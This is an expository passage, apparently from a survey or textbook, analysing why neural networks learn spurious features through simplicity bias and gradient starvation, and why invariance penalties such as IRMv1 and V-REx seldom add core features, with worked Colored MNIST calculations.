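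### A model with one core and one spurious feature

In the model of Chen and colleagues, each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and an input made of two patches, like two pieces of an image. One patch holds both features and the other holds only random noise $\xi$:

$$x_1 = y\,r\,v_1 + y\,s\,v_2, \qquad x_2 = \xi .$$

The core feature $v_1$ and the spurious feature $v_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The core feature disagrees with the label when the random sign $r$ is $-1$, which happens with probability $\alpha$. The spurious feature disagrees with the label when the random sign $s$ is $-1$, which happens with probability $\beta$. The rate $\alpha$ is the same in every environment, but $\beta$ varies, which makes $v_2$ spurious. Colored MNIST fits this pattern, with $\alpha = 0.25$ for shape and $\beta = 0.2$ and $0.1$ for colour in the two training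 environments.

The network is a small convolutional network with two layers. It applies $2m$ filters $w_{j,r}$ to both patches and adds up the results, half of them with a positive sign ($j=+1$) and half with a negative sign ($j=-1$):

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=\pm1}\frac{j}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\big[\psi(w_{j,r}^\top x_1)+\psi(w_{j,r}^\top x_2)\big].$$

Here $\psi$ is the activation function. Training changes the filters but not the second layer, whose weights stay at $1/m$ and $-1/m$.

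Each gradient step adds a combination of training patches to a filter, so the filter can only move in directions that occur in those patches. After $t$ steps it is therefore

$$w_{j,r}(t)=w_{j,r}(0)+j\,\gamma^{\text{core}}_{j,r}(t)\,v_1+j\,\gamma^{\text{spu}}_{j,r}(t)\,v_2+\sum_{i}\rho_{j,r,i}(t)\,\frac{\xi_i}{\lVert\xi_i\rVert^2}.$$

The two coefficients $\gamma$ measure how much of each feature the filter has learned, and $\rho_{j,r,i}$ measures how far the filter has memorised the noise in training example $i$.

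### How fast the two features grow

Chen and colleagues proved that ERM learns both features in this model. Their theorem assumes a linear activation ($\psi(z)=z$), plenty of data and little noise. It also assumes that both features predict the label better than chance and that the spurious one is more predictive on average, meaning $\alpha > (\beta_1+\beta_2)/2$. Under these conditions, both coefficients converge, and the spurious one grows more than the core one at every step.

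The update rule explains why. With step size $\eta$ and $n_e$ examples in environment $e$, one step adds the following to the core coefficient of every filter:

$$\frac{\eta}{m}\sum_e\frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\frac{r_i}{1+e^{\,y_i f(x_i)}} .$$

The rule for the spurious coefficient is the same, with $s_i$ in place of $r_i$. The update weights example $i$ by the fraction $1/(1+e^{y_i f(x_i)})$, which is close to 1 if the network is confidently wrong, 1/2 if the score is zero, and close to 0 if the network is confidently right.

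At the start of training all scores are close to zero, so every example has weight 1/2 and only the average signs matter. With the Colored MNIST rates, the average of $r$ is $1-2\times0.25=0.5$ and the average of $s$ over the two environments is $1-2\times0.15=0.7$. The first step therefore increases the core coefficient by $0.5\,\eta/m$ and the spurious one by $0.7\,\eta/m$.

The spurious feature, colour, keeps the larger coefficient because it is right in most of the examples where shape and colour disagree. Only these examples change the gap between the two coefficients, since the others push both by equal amounts. Colour alone is right in $0.25\times0.85=21.25\%$ of all examples and shape alone in $0.75\times0.15=11.25\%$. The gap widens until the examples that colour gets wrong have gained enough weight to balance the larger group. If training continues to that point, the coefficients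 are 1.10 for shape and 1.73 for colour, the same as in the worked example on last-layer retraining. ERM has then learned the core feature, but its predictions still follow colour when the two disagree.

The model also predicts that the core feature should dominate if it is the better predictor. Chen and colleagues trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST in which shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time and colour 20% or 25%. The initial growth rates are then 0.8 for shape and 0.55 for colour. ERM reached 73.1% test accuracy, compared with 17.1% on the original version, which is a change in the predicted direction. However, in the linear model shape would override colour whenever the two conflict, so accuracy should match the oracle score of 86.6%, which is 13.5 points higher than the real network achieved. Shape is probably less clear in some images than in others, and colour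 would then determine the prediction in the unclear ones.

### What the linear model leaves out

With a linear activation, the network is equivalent to logistic regression on its inputs. Both features are present in the input as separate directions, and "learning" one means increasing its weight. The theorem therefore can't show whether a network would learn a feature that it has to compute from the input, such as the shape of a truck.

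Chen and colleagues present the theorem as explaining why retraining the final layer works. It explains how a network can learn the core feature and still fail, but not how a new final layer can separate the two features, because all the filters receive the same updates and the learned part of each one is therefore the same mixture of shape and colour. A new final layer can change the size of this mixture but not its proportions, except by using small random differences from initialisation. For last-layer retraining to work well, the filters must learn different things, which requires a nonlinear activation.

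When both layers train, a larger weight in one speeds up growth in the other, so a small early lead can compound. Keeping the second layer fixed also removes this effect. Assuming little noise prevents the network from memorising the examples where the spurious feature predicts the wrong label, although such memorisation is one way a network can avoid learning the core feature.

For nonlinear activations, Chen and colleagues only outline an argument. It relies on an earlier proof that a wide two-layer network stays close to a linear model early in training, but that proof uses squared error instead of the logistic loss. The argument doesn't cover later training, when the network stops behaving like a linear model.

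### Simplicity bias

In Chen and colleagues' model, the features differ in how well they predict the label but are equally easy to use. Shah and colleagues proved a theorem for two features that predict the label equally well, in fact perfectly, but differ in simplicity. The simple coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ according to the label. The other, a "3-slab" coordinate, is 0 for one class and either $+1$ or $-1$ for the other, so a classifier needs two thresholds to use it. The remaining coordinates are noise.

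They trained the hidden layer of a network with $k$ ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. After a fixed number of steps, the test error was close to zero. Each unit's weight on the simple coordinate was about $2/\sqrt{k}$, while its weight on the slab coordinate had hardly changed from its random starting value. The ratio of the first weight to the second grows roughly as the square root of the number of inputs. The result holds even if the classes are much further apart on the slab coordinate, so the network hardly learns the feature that would make it more robust.

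Chen and colleagues' growth rule suggests why. A weight's initial growth depends on the average product of the coordinate and the label. If $+1$ and $-1$ are equally common in the outer bands of the slab, that average is zero for both classes, even though the coordinate determines the label, so a network that is still nearly linear gets almost no signal from the slab coordinate. By the time some units could respond to one band and not the other, the network may already have used the simple coordinate to reduce the loss to almost zero.

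The preference is for the simplest feature available, even when that feature is not linear. On data without a linear feature, where one feature alternated over five bands and the others over seven, the networks relied only on the five-band feature. Common remedies did not solve the problem on these datasets. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks helped somewhat, but the combined classifier still used none of the complex features. Networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to the input also used none of them.

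The theorem describes the network after a fixed number of steps, on data where the simple feature is never wrong. It doesn't show what happens if training continues and the simple feature sometimes fails. Morwani and colleagues later rigorously defined simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer, but their definition doesn't extend to deep networks.

### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation explains why a network may stop learning once it has found one good feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for a case in which one feature appears in every example of a class and another appears in only some. The common feature slowed the learning of the rarer one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed the idea into a more general theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

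The cause is the example weight $1/(1+e^{yf(x)})$ in the update rule above. Suppose the network learns the background first and gives a waterbird on water a score of 4. The weight of that example drops from 0.5 to 0.018, about a 28th of its initial value. The same weight multiplies the updates for every feature in the image, so the update for the bird's shape shrinks by the same factor. Images like this one then contribute little to learning the shape, however informative it is.

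Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated this on points in a plane, using a network with 500 hidden units. When a straight line could not quite separate the classes, the network used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary. When they moved the classes slightly apart, so that the horizontal coordinate alone separated them by a small margin, the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, several kinds of regularisation, another optimiser and a different architecture did not change this. In the first case, a few points that the horizontal coordinate could not classify were enough to make the network use the vertical one, much as a few exceptions let networks learn the lower pictures in Dominoes.

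Their formal definition treats a feature as a direction in the space of the network's gradients, with a strength $s_j$. The response $z_j^*$ measures how much the trained network's output uses feature $j$. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces the response to feature 2:

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)}<0 .$$

They proved that this happens for two features of unequal strength that overlap slightly in the training examples. The proof applies to extremely wide networks whose features barely change in training, so the network behaves like a linear model on top of fixed features. In that setting a starved feature is still present, but the output depends little on it. The theorem is therefore equally consistent with a badly weighted final layer and a missing feature.

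The theory led to spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert f\rVert^2$. This keeps the network's outputs from growing so large that the examples stop contributing to training. On Colored MNIST, test accuracy rose from 23.7% with ERM to 68.4%, about the same as IRM's 67.1%, although spectral decoupling did not use information about which environment each example came from. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned all the methods on the test environment, so the figures show what each can achieve in principle.

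They also tested the networks on images with the reversed colours but no digits. ERM and spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both networks had learned the colour rule. IRM scored 49.6%, as expected from a network that ignores colour. Spectral decoupling had left the colour feature in place but made the network much less confident in it, so the shape outweighed it when a digit was present.

This result supports part of the theory, since limiting confidence changes which feature determines the prediction. It doesn't show that the method learned a better shape feature, because nobody refitted the final layers of the two networks on balanced data. On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, less than DFR achieved with ERM features.

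Starvation can also be useful when the strongest feature is reliable in the test data too, because it keeps the network from fitting weaker features that may be noise.

### Complexity and correlation together

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) varied both the simplicity of the spurious feature and its correlation with the label in the same experiment. The inputs are strings of bits coded as $+1$ and $-1$. In the parity version, the core feature is the product of $c$ bits and always equals the label. The spurious feature is the product of $s$ other bits and equals the label in a fraction $1-\beta$ of the examples. A network takes much longer to learn products of more bits.

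For a two-layer ReLU network with $n$ input bits, their analysis gives the initial learning signals for the two features. Leaving out constants, the ratio is

$$\frac{\text{signal for the spurious feature}}{\text{signal for the core feature}}\approx(1-2\beta)\,n^{(c-s)/2}.$$

The factor $1-2\beta$ also gave the 0.7 for colour in Chen and colleagues' model. The other factor, the effect of complexity, can be far larger. With 100 bits and a spurious feature that uses two bits fewer than the core feature, this factor is 100. Even a spurious feature that agrees with the label only 51% of the time then has a signal twice as strong as that of a core feature that is always right. If the two features are equally complex, the core feature has the stronger signal whenever $\beta$ is above zero.

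After the network has learned the spurious feature, its best score from that feature alone is $\pm\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}$. The examples in which the feature is right, a share $1-\beta$ of the total, then have weight $\beta$. The exceptions, a share $\beta$, have weight $1-\beta$. The average weight is therefore $2\beta(1-\beta)$, compared with 1/2 at the start, and the gradient for the core feature shrinks by the factor

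$$\frac{2\beta(1-\beta)}{1/2}=4\beta(1-\beta).$$

The share of its gradient that the core feature keeps is a simple measure of gradient starvation. That share is 75% when the spurious feature agrees with the label 75% of the time, 36% at 90% agreement, 19% at 95%, 4% at 99% and zero at 100%.

In simulations with a constant supply of new examples, stronger correlations and simpler spurious features both delayed learning of the core feature. The delay was small until the correlation passed a threshold, then grew abruptly. Even a spurious feature nearly as complex as the core one slowed learning. The network still learned the core feature perfectly in the end, even at 99% agreement. With a limited dataset, however, slower learning led to worse final performance.

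After the network learned the core feature, the spurious feature faded late in training at 60% agreement, but at high agreement it remained in both the hidden layer and the final layer's weights. It remained because using it still slightly reduces the loss on the many examples where it is right. With 90% agreement, the best contribution from the spurious feature is a score of 2.20 before the network has learned anything else. As the core feature's score grows, this best contribution falls towards 1.10 but does not reach zero.

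Most hidden units specialised in either the core or the spurious feature, a separation that the linear model lacked. Qiu and colleagues found that last-layer retraining worked mainly by reducing the weights of the spurious units, and that it helped most early in training, when the core feature was present but still weak. In their theory, they assume this separation and do not prove it. They also analyse each phase of learning separately, with assumptions about how it begins.

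### Late learning and no learning

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) removed several of these assumptions. They trained both layers of a ReLU network together by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on small batches of examples. The core feature is the XOR of two bits, and the spurious feature is a third bit.

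Their proof divides training into three stages. At first, each unit's weight on the spurious bit takes the sign of the unit's weight in the second layer. Once the signs match, the two weights reinforce each other and the spurious feature grows exponentially. The core feature can grow at a similar rate, but its initial push is smaller by a factor of about the square root of the number of input bits. Finally, the network becomes confident on the majority of examples, and the core feature almost stops growing.

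The theorem applies to extreme correlations, where the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero faster than $1/\log d$ as the number of input bits $d$ increases. Training lasts about as long as it would take to learn XOR without a spurious feature. By the end, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions.

LaBonte and Muthukumar studied the case of a fixed share of exceptions using simulations and a simplified calculation for one unit. In some simulations with 100 bits and more exceptions, several units began to learn XOR at around step 500. The network ended with separate groups of units for XOR and the spurious feature. It kept the spurious feature, as Qiu and colleagues had found.

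In the simplified calculation, the spurious feature has already reached its equilibrium and the core weight starts small. The core weight then grows exponentially at the rate

$$2\beta(1-\beta)\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}.$$

This includes the average example weight $2\beta(1-\beta)$ from Qiu and colleagues' analysis. The table gives the time until the core weight overtakes the spurious one if it starts at 0.01. Time is the number of steps times the learning rate.

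| Spurious feature agrees with label | Core gradient remaining, $4\beta(1-\beta)$ | Time until the core weight is larger |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36% | 13 |
| 95% | 19% | 18 |
| 99% | 4% | 59 |
| 99.9% | 0.4% | 404 |

Only the ratios between these times mean much, because the calculation follows a single unit and leaves out the first stages of training. The ratios suggest that the core feature is eventually learned if there are some exceptions, and that the delay grows quickly as the exceptions become rarer. A network will not learn the core feature if training stops too early or if it memorises the exceptions first. Memorisation could not happen in these simulations because every batch contained new examples.

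### The optimiser also affects which features are learned

All of these models use plain gradient descent or SGD. Many optimisers first multiply the gradient by a matrix called a preconditioner, usually to speed up training. Yoshida and Nitanda (2025), in *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?*, studied how this affects the features. For the first layer they used the covariance matrix of the inputs raised to a power $p$. A direction in which the inputs have variance $s^2$ then influences learning in proportion to

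$$s^{2(p+1)} .$$

Plain gradient descent corresponds to $p=0$. If the inputs have variance 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the first has 100 times as much influence as the second. At $p=-1$ the two have equal influence, and at $p=-2$ the low-variance direction has 100 times as much.

They proved that the choice can matter even when it doesn't affect the final loss. Their theorem concerns a single ReLU unit and a target that depends equally on every direction after rescaling. Every value of $p$ leads to the same final loss, but a higher $p$ makes the trained unit respond more to high-variance directions. If the initial weights are very small, the unit ends up responding almost only to the highest-variance direction when $p$ is above $-1$, and almost only to the lowest-variance direction when $p$ is below $-1$.

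In Chen and colleagues' model too, how fast a network learns a feature depends on the feature's scale as well as its correlation with the label. They gave both features length 1, but doubling the length of the core feature would quadruple the initial growth of the network's response to it, from 0.5 to 2.0, compared with 0.7 for the spurious feature.

Yoshida and Nitanda trained a two-layer network on 200 noisy examples with ten inputs. Test results were better with a higher $p$ when the signal was in the highest-variance direction, and with a lower $p$ when it was in the lowest-variance direction. They also found that out-of-distribution accuracy improved when the preconditioner emphasised the directions of the core feature and suppressed those of the spurious feature. Choosing $p$ this way requires knowing which directions those are. For transfer to later tasks, they recommend $p=-1$, which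 avoids discarding directions that aren't useful for the first task.

### Learning strongly and learning broadly

How much a network's features change during training depends on the set-up. In "lazy" training, the features stay close to their random initial values and the network fits the data mainly by reweighting them. In "rich" training, the features change to suit the task. The theory of gradient starvation assumes lazy training, while LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a network whose features change substantially.

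Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, measured richness from the arrangement of the features. For each class, they considered the cloud of feature vectors that a network produces for its images. Their measure, manifold capacity, is high if a linear classifier can separate the clouds using few dimensions. It is approximately

$$\frac{1+R^{-2}}{D},$$

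where $R$ is the effective radius of the clouds relative to the distance of their centres from the origin, and $D$ is their effective number of dimensions. Halving the radius from 1 to 0.5 raises the capacity 2.5 times if the dimension stays the same.

The experiments varied how fast the earlier layers learned relative to the final layer. In image networks such as VGG-11, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, capacity rose more when training was richer. Capacity tracked the degree of feature learning better than conventional measures such as the change in the weights. Test accuracy improved in both rich and lazy training.

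Chou and colleagues also found that very rich learning can reduce transfer to new classes. A plausible reason is that capacity rises when the differences within each class shrink. The difference between two breeds of dog doesn't help a network that only has to recognise dogs, but it matters if the breeds later become separate classes. A core feature could disappear in the same way if the network barely needs it to predict the training labels.

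### How well the small models predict deep networks

The starvation factor agrees fairly well with Kirichenko and colleagues' results on five-colour MNIST. As colour's agreement with the label rose from 80% to 95%, the factor $4\beta(1-\beta)$ fell from 0.64 to 0.19, but worst-group accuracy after DFR fell by only about two points. At 99.5% agreement, the factor is 0.02, and accuracy fell a further 11 points. This makes sense if starvation mainly delays learning and the network trains long enough to make up for moderate delays. The formula is for two classes, though, so the comparison with a five-class task is only approximate. With a perfect correlation the factor is zero, so the shape information that DFR still found must have come from the initial weights or from an early stage of training, before colour dominated learning.

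The absence of the XOR feature from Hermann and Lampinen's networks is harder to reconcile with the simulations, because the easy feature often predicted the wrong label in their data. But their networks were trained repeatedly on the same limited set of bit strings and could memorise the exceptions, while LaBonte and Muthukumar's were trained on new strings at every step.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether networks trained on Waterbirds, Dominoes and Colored MNIST represent core and spurious features in separate groups of units. They fitted a separate new final layer to each feature and found that few units had large weights in both layers. This is consistent with the nearly additive scores that Kirichenko and colleagues measured on Waterbirds. However, Le and colleagues found mixed neurons in a skin-lesion network, which suggests that the separation is not universal. Such overlap is impossible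 in the small models because the two features are in different coordinates.

Network size also affects how much a model relies on spurious features. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) varied the complexity of the boundary between classes in an artificial dataset. A network of fixed size relied more on the spurious feature as the core task became harder, while at a given difficulty larger networks were more robust. This agrees with the analysis by Qiu and colleagues, in which units that have learned the spurious feature no longer learn the core one, so a small network can run out of units for learning the core feature.

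The studies also differ in how they treat randomness in training. Chen et al. and Pezeshki et al. analyse smooth descent on the whole training set, whereas *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) found that randomness in the data can keep a spurious feature dominant.

Depth is the largest omission from the two-layer models. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed and clean data to measure how much each layer contributed to the loss of accuracy on clean test images. The damage was spread over the whole network, with shallow layers mainly encoding the spurious feature and deep layers mainly losing the core one. In a two-layer model, neglect can only come from slow learning, because there are no later layers in which a feature could disappear after the network has computed it. Uselis and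 Oh got better scores from earlier layers, which also suggests that deep networks can lose features they have already computed.

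## Why invariance penalties seldom add features

Under ERM, a core feature keeps growing as long as it reduces the loss. To add a feature that ERM misses, an invariance penalty would have to make that feature grow faster. The penalties in IRM and V-REx mostly restrain features, though they can still change which of the learned features determines the prediction. This restraint is easiest to see in IRMv1, where one can work out the penalty by hand.

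### How the IRMv1 penalty acts on a single feature

Consider a predictor for Colored MNIST that uses only colour. Its score is $bc$, where $c$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the colour and $b$ is the weight. In an environment where colour disagrees with the label at rate $\beta$, multiplying the score by a factor $w$ gives the average loss

$$R_e(w)=(1-\beta)\ln(1+e^{-wb})+\beta\ln(1+e^{wb}).$$

Its slope at $w=1$ is

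$$b\,\big(\beta-\sigma(-b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

IRMv1 squares this slope in each environment and adds up the squares. A score of size $b$ corresponds to an error probability of $\sigma(-b)$, so the slope is zero when that probability equals the real error rate. It is also zero when $b=0$, because scaling a score of zero leaves it at zero.

In the two training environments, $\beta$ is 0.1 and 0.2, and the matching weights are the 2.20 and 1.39 worked out earlier. Because these weights differ, the slope is zero in both environments only when $b=0$. For a shape-only predictor, the slope is zero in both environments when the weight is $\ln 3\approx1.10$ or 0. The table gives the sum of the two squared slopes, before multiplying by the penalty strength $\lambda$.

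| Weight | Colour only | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.027 | 0.008 |
| 1.10 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 1.73 | 0.015 | 0.060 |

The penalty therefore singles out the shape rule, as intended, but training has difficulty reaching it. The network is initialised near zero, where the penalty is already at its minimum. If the shape weight is a small number $a$, the loss pushes it up with a gradient of 0.5, and the penalty, which is about $\lambda a^2/8$, pushes it back with a gradient of $\lambda a/4$. The two balance at $a=2/\lambda$, which is only 0.02 for $\lambda=100$.

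The weight has to cross a barrier to reach 1.10. At $\lambda=100$, the penalty rises to about 0.81 on the way, while moving from 0 to 1.10 lowers the loss by only 0.26. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 16, gradient descent with small steps gets stuck near zero, even though the objective is lower beyond the barrier.

With both features available, the balance point near zero has a shape weight of $2/\lambda$ and a colour weight of zero. A tiny score can still have the right sign, so accuracy would not suffer in this idealised calculation. But in a real network, random initial weights and sampling error could easily overwhelm such a weak signal.

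### Three results for a two-layer network

Chen and colleagues proved three results about IRMv1 in the same two-layer model that they used for ERM. Each covers a different starting point.

Their Theorem 4.2 covers training with the penalty applied from the first step. It assumes a wide network, high-dimensional inputs with little noise, small initial weights and a heavy penalty ($\lambda$ at least of the order of one over the scale of the initial weights). Under these conditions, for any number of environments, training brings the slopes in all environments close to zero while the coefficients of both features remain negligible. The network satisfies the penalty by learning almost nothing, much as the shape weight was stuck at $2/\lambda$.

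Proposition 4.3 assumes a linear activation, enough data, and a network that ERM has trained until both coefficients stopped changing. Under these assumptions, the next step of IRMv1 raises the core coefficient and lowers the spurious one.

The Colored MNIST example shows why. ERM ends with weights of 1.10 for shape and 1.73 for colour. At that point the slope is $-0.058$ in the environment where colour is more reliable, so larger scores would reduce the loss there, and $+0.058$ in the other, where smaller scores would reduce it. The two slopes cancel in the ERM objective but not in the penalty, which squares them. A gradient step on the penalty lowers the colour weight almost twice as much as it raises the shape weight.

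Corollary 4.4, which also assumes a linear activation and enough data, gives the opposite result when ERM has left the core feature weak and the spurious feature strong. In that case, the next step of IRMv1 weakens the core feature further. Chen and colleagues conclude that IRMv1 needs well-learned features to begin with, and that ERM can therefore limit what an OOD method achieves.

The corollary appears to need one more condition. With the Colored MNIST rates and a shape weight near zero, the penalty pushes the shape weight down only while the colour weight is below about 1.56. If the colour weight has reached 1.73, where ERM would settle using colour alone, both the loss and the penalty push the shape weight up. The corollary therefore applies better to a network whose ERM training stopped early than to one in which the spurious feature has converged.

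The proposition and the corollary each describe a single step, and both share the limits of the linear model discussed earlier. They explain why a penalty applied too early can stall training and why one applied later can change the balance between features. They do not settle whether a penalty could help a deep network compute new features.

### Penalties on frozen features

Chen and colleagues also trained networks with ERM, froze the feature extractors, and applied each OOD method only to the classifier on top. They compared this with the more common procedure, in which the features can change too. The table shows test accuracy for IRMv1, V-REx, IGA and Fishr. IGA penalises differences between the environments' average gradients, and Fishr penalises differences in the variance of their gradients within each environment. In the modified Colored MNIST, shape predicts the label better than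 colour.

| Method | Original, frozen | Original, free | Modified, frozen | Modified, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 12.4% | 17.1% | 73.8% | 73.1% |
| IRMv1 | 59.8% | 67.3% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| V-REx | 66.0% | 68.6% | 81.2% | 83.5% |
| Fishr | 67.7% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 77.3% |
| IGA | 62.4% | 51.2% | 73.7% | 74.2% |

On the original version, V-REx and IRMv1 achieve most of their improvement over ERM by using its features differently. With those features frozen, V-REx gains 53.6 points over ERM and IRMv1 gains 47.4. Training the features as well adds another 2.6 points for V-REx and 7.5 for IRMv1. Training the features with a penalty can also reduce performance, as it does for IGA on the original version and Fishr on the modified one.

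The smaller second gains may partly reflect better features. However, the frozen and free networks already differed before the penalties, as their ERM scores show, and the free networks have more parameters for reweighting existing features. Nobody refitted the free networks' final layers on balanced data, which would have distinguished better features from reweighting.

The results on WILDS are less dramatic. Starting from ERM-trained networks, IRMv1 raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 55.5% to 68.8%, and V-REx raised it to 69.0%. DFR, which uses extra data, reached 77.3% with ERM features, so those features could support a better classifier than training with either penalty produced. On the other five datasets, neither method gained more than 1.4 points over ERM, and V-REx scored 2.7 points below ERM on the tissue slides.

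### Too strong to optimise and too weak to enforce

Chen and colleagues' results suggest training with ERM first and adding the penalty afterwards. Most proponents of these methods recommend this, but it works unreliably. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) tested nine OOD methods on Colored MNIST after 0 to 250 epochs (passes through the training data) of ERM training. They tried five penalty strengths for each method and used test accuracy to choose the best strength and stopping point, which gave every method a large advantage.

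Without ERM training first, all nine methods failed at every penalty strength. In a related comparison, starting from ERM-trained weights instead of random ones raised accuracy from 54.0% to 68.9% for IRMv1 and from 53.1% to 69.3% for V-REx. But the best amount of ERM training varied from method to method, and too much could lower accuracy by more than 20 points. Even with the right amount, accuracy stayed below the 72.1% of a network trained only on the digit's shape.

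These failures suggest that the penalties are too strong, but Zhang and colleagues showed that they are also too weak to keep a network at the right solution. They first trained a network on digits without the colour cue, so that it learned the right solution, and then continued training on the coloured digits with the largest penalty in their range. Under all six methods tested, the network moved away from that solution, and test accuracy fell as it came to rely on colour.

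The worked example has both faults. A penalty strength of about 16 is enough to trap a shape-only predictor near zero. Yet with both features available and a strength of 1,000, the best solution near the shape rule has weights of about 1.22 for shape and 0.16 for colour. Raising the shape weight and raising the colour weight change the slopes in opposite directions, so raising both together reduces the loss but barely affects the penalty. This colour weight would not change any prediction in the idealised model, but it could change the prediction for an image whose digit is hard to read.

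The same penalty can thus be far too strong at one point in training and too weak at another, and no single value of $\lambda$ can correct both. Zhang and colleagues mention that the constraint itself may also cause the drift by allowing solutions that use colour, in which case a better optimiser would not help. Their remedy was to build a broader set of features before applying the penalty.

### Failures that perfect optimisation would not fix

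Two theoretical papers examined what solution IRM would reach with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) uses a model in which the core features have the same distribution in every environment for a given label, while the means and variances of the $d_e$ spurious features depend on the environment. The network's input is a function of all these features, from which they can be recovered.

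For a linear function, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only core features if the number of training environments exceeds $d_e$. Otherwise, the IRM solution uses spurious features, and some predictor that uses only spurious features has a lower loss than the best core-only predictor.

Spurious features can satisfy the IRM constraint when they are combined. Suppose two of them have averages of 1 and 3 for positive examples in one environment, and 3 and 1 in the other. The averages for negative examples have the opposite signs, and every variance is 1. Each feature's average changes between environments, but their sum has an average of 4 and a variance of 2 in both. The best weight on the sum is therefore the same in both environments, so the sum satisfies the constraint. If the core feature has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, the sum also separates the classes much better than the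 core feature does. A third environment with averages of 1 and 1 would break the invariance, because the sum's average would drop to 2.

Photographs can contain many spurious features, but a benchmark such as PACS has only four environments. Arjovsky and colleagues found that two environments were often enough in their experiments, probably because no combination of spurious features in those problems behaved the same way in both. Colored MNIST has only one spurious feature, so two environments are enough.

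The result for nonlinear functions is worse for IRM. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that behaves almost exactly like the best core-only predictor on the training environments and nearly minimises the penalised objective. In test environments far from the training ones, it makes the same predictions as ERM on almost every input. If the spurious correlations reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. The objective alone therefore cannot rule out this predictor, but gradient descent may not find it. Similar results hold for V-REx and other alternatives to IRM.

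Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a different problem that can occur with a single spurious feature. The original form of IRM allows any classifier on top of the extractor, but IRMv1 tests only whether stretching or shrinking the score would reduce the loss. A predictor that uses colour can satisfy this weaker condition.

With the squared loss, the failure comes down to two equations. Let the score be $as+bc$, for shape $s$ and colour $c$. Write $\kappa$ for the average product of shape and label, and $k_e$ for the average product of colour and label in environment $e$. The slope is zero in that environment if

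$$a^2+b^2+2ab\,\kappa k_e=a\kappa+b k_e .$$

The terms with $k_e$ cancel when $a=1/(2\kappa)$, and the rest cancel when $a^2+b^2=1/2$. If both conditions hold, the equation is true for every $k_e$, so adding training environments cannot reveal that the model uses colour. A solution with a nonzero colour weight exists when $\kappa^2$ is above 1/2, which means shape disagrees with the label less than about 14.6% of the time. In the original Colored MNIST, shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time, so this failure does not occur.

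It does occur when the rate is 10%, a case Kamath and colleagues considered with training environments in which colour is wrong 20% and 25% of the time. The restricted form of IRM gives shape a weight of about 0.63 and colour a weight of about 0.33. The table gives the expected loss of each predictor.

| Environment | ERM | Original IRM | IRM with the stretching test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour wrong 20% of the time | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
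| Colour wrong 25% of the time | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Colour wrong 90% of the time | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

When colour reverses, the practical form of IRM has a higher loss than ERM. All three predictors predict from shape whenever shape and colour disagree, so they have the same accuracy and differ only in confidence. The example proves that a spurious feature can pass the practical test, but it does not by itself explain low accuracy. Kamath and colleagues also found IRM "extremely fragile to sampling", because a rule that is invariant across populations is usually not exactly invariant across finite samples.

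These failures concern which of the available features the predictor uses. In both papers, the extractor could recover the core feature perfectly, but the objective still favoured or allowed a predictor that used something else.

### A physical theory of penalties

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, give a more general account of how penalties affect features, based on Landau's theory of phase transitions. That theory describes, for example, how a magnet loses its magnetisation as the temperature rises. In their model, a feature contributes to the output through the product of two weights, one in each layer, written $u=w\theta$. They approximate each penalty near $u=0$ by its lowest-order terms in the two weights.

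The lowest power determines what a stronger penalty does. Let $p$ be the strength of the feature's link with the label, $\gamma$ its sensitivity to the environment, $\mu$ the strength of the usual penalty on large weights and $m$ the curvature of the loss. With a quadratic penalty of strength $\lambda_2$ and a quartic one of strength $\lambda_4$, training settles at

$$|u|=\frac{\max\big\{0,\;p-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}\big\}}{m+\lambda_4\gamma}.$$

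In one experiment, Wang and colleagues set $p=0.5$, $m=2.25$, $\gamma=1$ and $\mu=0.2$. Without an environment penalty, $u$ is 0.133. A quadratic penalty of strength 1.05 reduces it to exactly zero. A quartic penalty of the same strength reduces it only to 0.091, and even a strength of 100 leaves it at 0.003. A range of quadratic penalty strengths can therefore remove a spurious feature and keep a core one, if the core feature is less sensitive to the environment relative to its link with the label.

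The formula also supports the view that penalties don't add features. Increasing the strength of either penalty can only reduce $u$. If a feature is too weakly linked to the label to grow under ERM ($p\le\mu$), neither penalty will make it appear.

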